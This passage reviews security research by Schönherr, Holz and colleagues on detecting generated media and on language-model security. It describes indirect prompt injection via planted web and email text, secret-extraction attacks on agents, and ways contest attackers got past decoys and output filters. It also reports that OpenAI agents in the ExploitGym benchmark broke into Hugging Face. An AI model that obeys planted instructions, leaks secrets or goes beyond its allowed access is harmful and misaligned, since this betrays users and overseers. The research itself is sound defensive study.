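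Both produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold for accepting a recording as real. A stricter threshold accepts fewer generated recordings but rejects more real ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real recordings as often as it accepts generated ones. A rate of 0.05 means that it rejects 5% of real recordings and accepts 5% of generated ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and a rate near 1 means the detector mislabels almost every recording.

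RawNet2 overfitted to individual vocoders. After training only on MelGAN, it had an equal error rate of 0.001 on new MelGAN clips but 0.525 on HiFi-GAN, no better than guessing. Training on several vocoders helped. When Frank and Schönherr trained on every English vocoder set except HiFi-GAN, the equal error rate on HiFi-GAN was 0.196 for RawNet2 and 0.047 for the mixture model.

The Japanese recordings were a harder test, with a new speaker, language and recording setup. Some versions of RawNet2 classified them almost perfectly, while others had error rates above 0.9. In a simulated phone call, the mixture model's error never exceeded 0.003, but RawNet2 became much less accurate.

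Frank and Schönherr conclude that neural networks performed better overall but the mixture models were more robust. Their tables support the second point better than the first. In the experiments that left out one vocoder, the best version of RawNet2, a neural network, had an average error of 0.040, compared with 0.058 for the best mixture model. But averaged over all seven versions of each detector, the error was 0.13 for RawNet2 and 0.07 for the mixture model.

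WaveFake also states that most of its data comes from a single speaker and that it did not test adversarial examples. All the vocoders date from 2021 or earlier, so these error rates can't be taken as estimates for today's cloned voices. The large gap between familiar and unfamiliar vocoders is a reason to retest any detector trained on WaveFake before using it on newer speech.

### Attacks on image detectors

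An attacker can also alter a generated image to fool a detector. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues tested such attacks under conditions closer to those on social media in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024). Schönherr is the senior author of the paper, which appeared at the security conference DIMVA in 2026.

The team attacked four detectors. Corvi is a conventional image network. UnivFD adds a simple classifier to CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with text. The other two are versions of DRCT, which learns from real photographs and copies of them made by a diffusion model. The test set had 1,500 images, half of them real. The generated half came from Stable Diffusion, GPT-4o and a collection chosen because people mistake its images for photographs.

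In the strongest black-box attack, the attacker computed gradients on the other three detectors and randomly resized the image at each step so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack altered both generated and real images so that the target detector would misclassify them.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. The average for the four detectors was 87.5% on unaltered images and about 2% after the attack, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

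Social media platforms shrink and compress uploaded images, which might destroy a delicate perturbation. Mavali and colleagues simulated this, because the platforms' rules prevented tests on the real sites. Typical processing reduced images to 75% of their size and applied JPEG compression. Severe processing also added blur and noise and used stronger compression. The paper's overall averages differ from the averages of its results for the individual data sets, so the table gives both:

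| Processing | AUROC without attack | AUROC with attack, overall figure | AUROC with attack, averaged from individual data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.0% | 2% |
| Typical | 80.1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Severe | 66.6% | 28.2% | 44% |

By either set of figures, the detectors were useless after the attack. Severe processing weakened the attack but also made the detectors perform worse on unattacked images.

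The setup favoured the attacker because all four detectors were trained on the same set of Stable Diffusion images, so the three used to prepare the attack probably resembled the fourth more than an outsider's substitutes would. The test on HIVE, a commercial detector whose workings are secret, avoids this problem and is better evidence of what an outsider can do, though the effect was smaller and the sample was only 200 images. HIVE's AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, it caught 99% of generated images before the attack and 30% after it. The company confirmed the results.

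As a defence, Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP network inside UnivFD with a version trained to resist perturbations. The detector's AUROC under the strongest attack rose from almost zero to over 70%, but its AUROC on clean images fell from 91.4% to 84.4%. The team tested the new version only against its earlier attacks, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

Other detectors have similar problems. *RAID* (2025) tests seven recent detectors on a collection of adversarial images made for that purpose and concludes that they are not reliable enough for wide use. Mavali and colleagues object that its perturbations are large enough to visibly spoil the images.

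### How well people do

If detectors fail, viewers and listeners have to judge for themselves. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people recognise generated media. Schönherr and Holz, both then at CISPA, were among the authors. The team surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. It excluded those who had answered unusually fast or slowly, or had given every item the same rating, which left 2,609 participants.

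Each person judged only one medium, either 30 audio clips, 30 news texts or 32 portraits. Half of the items were real, but participants did not know the proportion. StyleGAN2 generated the fake portraits, a speech generator that used HiFi-GAN produced the fake voices, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the fake articles by continuing a real headline and summary.

| Medium | United States | Germany | China |
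|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.57% | 59.15% | 51.73% |
| Images | 48.58% | 45.90% | 49.93% |
| Text | 51.50% | 54.48% | 52.45% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People tended to believe everything was real, and Americans and Germans judged generated faces to be human more often than real ones. The German result for audio stands out, but Frank and colleagues suspect that the German voices were worse, because they sounded more robotic.

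The comparison with everyday life is limited because other researchers had selected the portraits to exclude visible errors, which made the task harder than a random sample would have. The Chinese sample was also less representative. The survey company recruited by national quotas, but only 23 of the 912 Chinese participants in the final sample were 65 or older. The generators are now several years old, and there is little reason to expect people to do better with newer ones.

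### What labels do

Labels could spare people from having to judge whether content is generated. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, including Schönherr and Holz, 2025) reports a study of labelling, separate from the survey of human detection. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference paper describe the same study, which began with five online focus groups with 18 people. Most liked the idea of labels but worried about dishonest users, unreliable detectors and the power of platforms to decide what gets a label.

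The team then surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone saw the same 24 posts, each with a picture and a claim, and judged whether the claim was true. Half of the pictures were generated and half were made by people, and half of each kind came with a false claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every generated picture. For another group, a third of the pictures were mislabelled, so some generated ones had no label and some real photographs had one.

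When generated pictures were labelled, people correctly rejected the false claims that accompanied them slightly more often (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without labels). But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with generated pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with real photographs. People seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how the picture was made.

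Labels made people trust unlabelled pictures with false claims more, at least when the pictures were real photographs used misleadingly. The evidence is less direct for generated pictures that were left unlabelled. People in the mislabelling group believed false claims with generated pictures more often than people who saw every label. That comparison shows the effect of a missing label, but not whether a missing label is worse than having no labels at all.

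The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims that a person believed, FA is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general leaning towards belief or doubt, that means about 59% correct answers without labels and 58% with them. The overall harm was small, and it may not be real, because the result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

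In a separate study, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) also found evidence of this side effect. They showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts, and seeing labelled content made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as a label's effect on the image it was attached to. The study measured whether images seemed authentic, not whether people believed a claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which labels on headlines had no effect on unlabelled ones, so the effect may depend on the medium.

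Even so, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels in the survey wanted them on real platforms. Koltermann (2026) wrote in June, in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, that the European Union would require labels on certain generated content from August of that year. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain what a label means, let people appeal against wrong labels, and keep their other measures against misinformation. They also suggest marking authentic photographs, as YouTube has begun to do for some videos whose files carry a signed record of their origin.

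## What have they found about the security of language models and their applications?

An attacker who can get text into a language model's input can often make the model follow instructions its user never gave. Schönherr, Holz and their colleagues have demonstrated this on search assistants, chatbots and agents with access to tools such as email. The defences they tested made the attacks less successful but did not reliably stop them. Holz has since studied how well models can attack other software.

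### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could reach other people's chatbots by planting instructions in web pages, emails and code. Holz, Fritz and Sahar Abdelnabi, all then at CISPA, co-wrote the paper, which named this attack indirect prompt injection. Until early 2023, researchers had mostly assumed that attackers typed malicious requests into a chatbot themselves. The hidden voice commands of 2018 were an earlier case of instructions carried inside ordinary input.

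The attack works because the model receives instructions and retrieved documents as one text. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whispers in the Machine* that special tokens mark where each part begins, and that training encourages models to prioritize the developer's instructions. But nothing enforces that priority, so a sentence planted in a document can influence the reply much as a genuine instruction would.

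Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock chat application that ran on GPT-4 and could save notes. In one session, the model processed a text with planted instructions, which led it to copy part of them into its notes. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally. When the user asked about the previous conversation, the application retrieved the notes and added them to the model's input. The model then followed the planted instructions and answered in a pirate accent. This was harmless, but a real attacker could have stored harmful instructions in the same way.

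The team also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding text in a web page open beside it. The assistant denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, left a newspaper out of its answers, and tried to persuade a user to reveal their real name. It followed hidden instructions of a kind that its filters blocked when a user typed them. In a mock email application, a language model forwarded a malicious message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. An attack on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

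Greshake and colleagues used mock applications and web pages stored on their own computers to avoid harming anyone. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. They found the attacks easy to write, and many worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Attacks on commercial products followed. Evertz and colleagues mention a malicious email that made Microsoft's Copilot expose personal information, and a 2025 report of similar flaws in ChatGPT when connected to Google Drive.

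Greshake and colleagues had already noted that planted instructions are hard to filter out, because a simple filter may miss encoded instructions and a filter that can decode them may follow them.

### Can an agent keep a secret?

*Whispers in the Machine* tests such defences on agents. Evertz, Chlosta, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, all at CISPA, released the first version in 2024. The results here come from a revised version that appeared at the security conference DIMVA in 2026 and used models they accessed in November 2025.

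It is hard to measure whether an agent protects confidential information, because the same fact may be fine to share with a tax office and not with a shop. The researchers avoided this problem by hiding a specific string of characters, s, in one of the agent's tools and telling the agent to keep it secret. They record an interaction as a transcript

τ = (x_sys, x_usr, a₁, a₂, …, a_n)

where x_sys is the developer's instructions, x_usr is the user's request, and each a is either text from the model or a tool call with its result. A leak occurs if s appears in some aᵢ that the attacker can see. The last condition matters, because otherwise an agent would leak the secret merely by opening the file that contains it. The test looks for an exact copy, so it misses a secret that the model has paraphrased or encoded.

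In the first experiment, an agent had access to Gmail and Google Drive, and the user asked it to summarise an email. The email contained instructions to find a file and send its contents to an attacker. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 99% of 200 attempts.

In the main experiment, the team built ten agents from six openly available models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and gave them simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They tried 14 kinds of attack across 20 combinations of tools. When simply asked for the secret, most agents revealed it in 1% to 7% of attempts, but an agent using the largest Llama model did so in 39%. The attacks multiplied the rate by 1.3 for that model and by up to 8 for Google's Gemma 2. Extra training in tool use usually helped a little. The smallest models often leaked less, partly because they struggled to operate the tools.

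To find out how much the tools contributed, the researchers compared models that had the secret in their instructions, and no tools, with models that could retrieve it from a single tool:

| Model | Leaks under attack, no tools | Leaks under attack, one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | not tested | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 22.4% | 63.0% |
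| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | not tested | 30.3% |

Without tools, neither Llama 3.1 model revealed the secret in response to harmless questions. Adding a tool made the larger model far more vulnerable and the smaller one somewhat more vulnerable. Evertz and colleagues write that tools increase the risk even without an attacker, but all their single-tool tests used attacks.

They then tried five defences on the four agents trained for tool use. Two put markers around untrusted text, and three used another model to detect suspicious input. On average, the defences reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the agent. The largest Llama model still leaked in 24% of attempts. The published averages combine all five defences, so they don't show which worked best, and each defence was tested with only 20 attempts per agent and tool. The researchers report no attacks designed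 to defeat a particular defence, so the defences may look more effective than they are.

These results show that common add-on defences were still unreliable in late 2025, at least for models of this kind. They are weaker evidence about the strongest commercial systems of 2026, which the team did not test. The team also did not test designs such as CaMeL, which shields the main model by handing tool use to a separate one. Evertz and colleagues object that such designs often limit what an agent can do by itself.

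### The 2024 capture-the-flag contest

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether a defence can withstand attackers who adapt to it. Schönherr and Fritz were among the organisers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

Teams first built defences for a random six-character secret in the instructions of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. They could add instructions, filter the output with a conventional program, and have a language model edit the output. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for other tasks. In the second phase, teams could practise against each defence with random secrets before trying to extract the real one. They had ten guesses per defence and lost points for every conversation they used. Each time a team broke a defence,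 the points it was worth to all attackers fell by 15%, which rewarded teams that broke the hard defences.

The contest had 163 registered teams. 
Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44. Attackers obtained the correct secret in only 5,461 (4%) of their 137,063 conversations, but they broke all 44 defences at least once. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives little protection when an attacker can try thousands of times.

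The three winning defences all put false secrets in the instructions as decoys. Attackers got past these defences by collecting the decoys and telling the model to ignore them. They got past output filters by having the model describe the secret's characters in a different form, which the exact-match test in *Whispers in the Machine* would also miss. Some attackers used the filters to check their guesses, because a chatbot could respond differently when its output contained the real secret. Longer conversations also helped, as 15% of successful conversations had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the rest.

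Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that filtering is likely to fail even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect. Filtering less clearly defined material, such as other customers' data, should be even harder. But the models are now old, and a contest about six-character strings can't measure how well newer systems protect such data.

### Retrieved documents, hidden instructions and code

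Schönherr has also co-written studies of particular applications. *Rag 'n Roll* (2024) examines attacks on systems that look up documents before answering, often from public sources where an attacker can plant text. It tests the complete system, from the document collection to the answer, because earlier research had mostly studied these attacks in isolation.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that attackers will steal a developer's instructions. Its method replaces the instructions with numbers that have a similar effect on the model but don't correspond to readable text.

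The CodeLMSec benchmark by Hajipour, Hassler, Holz, Schönherr and Fritz systematically searches for security flaws in the code that language models write, without access to the models' inner workings. *SALLM* (2023) cites it in its own assessment of generated code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) tests models that analyse code by adding misleading patterns to programs and asking the models to predict their output. Accuracy fell to 8.9% for one model and 17.1% for another, and patterns written with GPT-4o also misled other models.

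### Common errors in this research

Experiments on language models are easy to get wrong. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse, senior author Schönherr and colleagues examined all 72 papers they found on language models and security at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The counts below include papers where a pitfall affected only part of the work or was likely but not certain.

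| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 |
|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model version | 62 |
| Testing on data the model may have seen in training | 47 |
| Applying results to models that were not tested | 34 |
| Cutting off input that is too long for the model | 24 |
| Using one fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 |
| Mistaking irrelevant patterns for success at the task | 22 |
| Training on unchecked internet data | 20 |
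| Relying on unchecked labels from a language model | 15 |
| Training on text from other language models | 10 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 16% of the cases. This does not make every paper's conclusions wrong. The most common pitfall, an unclear model version, mainly prevents others from repeating the work. Identifying pitfalls also took some judgement, and the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

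An experiment with the secret-keeping test from *Whispers in the Machine* shows why a model's version matters. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts, spread across 16 kinds of attack, on each of several versions of OpenAI's models. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6% of attempts and a later one in 16.1%, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. Differences between versions of GPT-4o were much smaller, from 0.1% to 1%, and some of them could be due to chance.

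Openly available models vary as well, because people often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits. CodeLlama, a model for writing code, leaked in 15% of attempts when one supplier compressed it to four bits and in 58% when another did. The two uncompressed versions differed by only about one percentage point.

None of the studies described above is among the 72 papers, but the same criteria apply to them. *Whispers in the Machine* lists its exact model versions, which is good practice. But all of these models were compressed to four bits, so the leak rates may not hold even for the uncompressed versions. The paper's conclusion that current agents in general can't be used safely with sensitive information goes beyond the models it tested. No one can repeat the Bing Chat demonstrations exactly, because Microsoft did not disclose the system's details and has since changed it. The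 contest's 4% success rate applies only to its models, defences and participants.

### ExploitGym

Holz has continued this research at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, with a project closer to his original field. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The researchers come from Holz's institute, three American universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

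An attacker who finds a flaw that crashes a program still has to work out how to exploit it, for example to run their own code on the victim's machine. ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can do this. It has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to obtain a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission. Another AI agent checks whether the attack used the intended flaw.

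The researchers first switched off standard protections, such as placing data at random locations in memory. They then repeated the tasks that each model had solved, with the protections on:

| Model | Successes, protections off | Successes, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
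| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The protections stopped most of the attacks, but the two best models got past them in dozens of cases. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by finding flaws other than the intended one. Counting these, the two models have similar totals, at 226 and 210.

Anthropic itself tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with a Claude agent as the only judge. In a comparison with human experts, this judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistaken, too few to change the ranking. The two-hour time limit also makes the results uncertain. *ExploitBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, limits the number of steps instead, because a time limit puts models at a disadvantage when their provider's service is slow. When given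 six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

Scores have risen quickly since then from Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 successes), although some of the increase may come from longer runs. OpenAI cited the benchmark when it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Penligent gives OpenAI's result as 33.7% with a longer running time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports the newest score, from November.

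In July 2026, OpenAI models taking this test gained unrestricted internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find help with the tasks, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*.

In that article, Holz describes AI as "an amplifier for existing capabilities" and rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons. He doubts that an individual could use Mythos to hack a bank, because an attacker still needs a target, a way in and a way to avoid detection. He is more worried about organised groups that combine such models with stolen passwords and phishing, and he expects the gap between ordinary criminals and state-backed attackers to narrow.

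Holz also thinks it would be negligent for operators of critical infrastructure to wait for regulation. He argues that laws can require transparency and reporting, but they are slow, and they can't easily separate harmful uses from useful ones because finding a flaw and exploiting it are technically so similar. He recommends installing updates quickly, using strong authentication, dividing networks so that one infected computer does not expose the rest, and monitoring for attacks.

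ExploitGym offers some evidence that developers can restrict harmful use. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. However, they used only their default prompts and did not try to evade the filters. An operator can't control which model an attacker uses, or whether its filters are on, so Holz's advice applies even if the filters work well.
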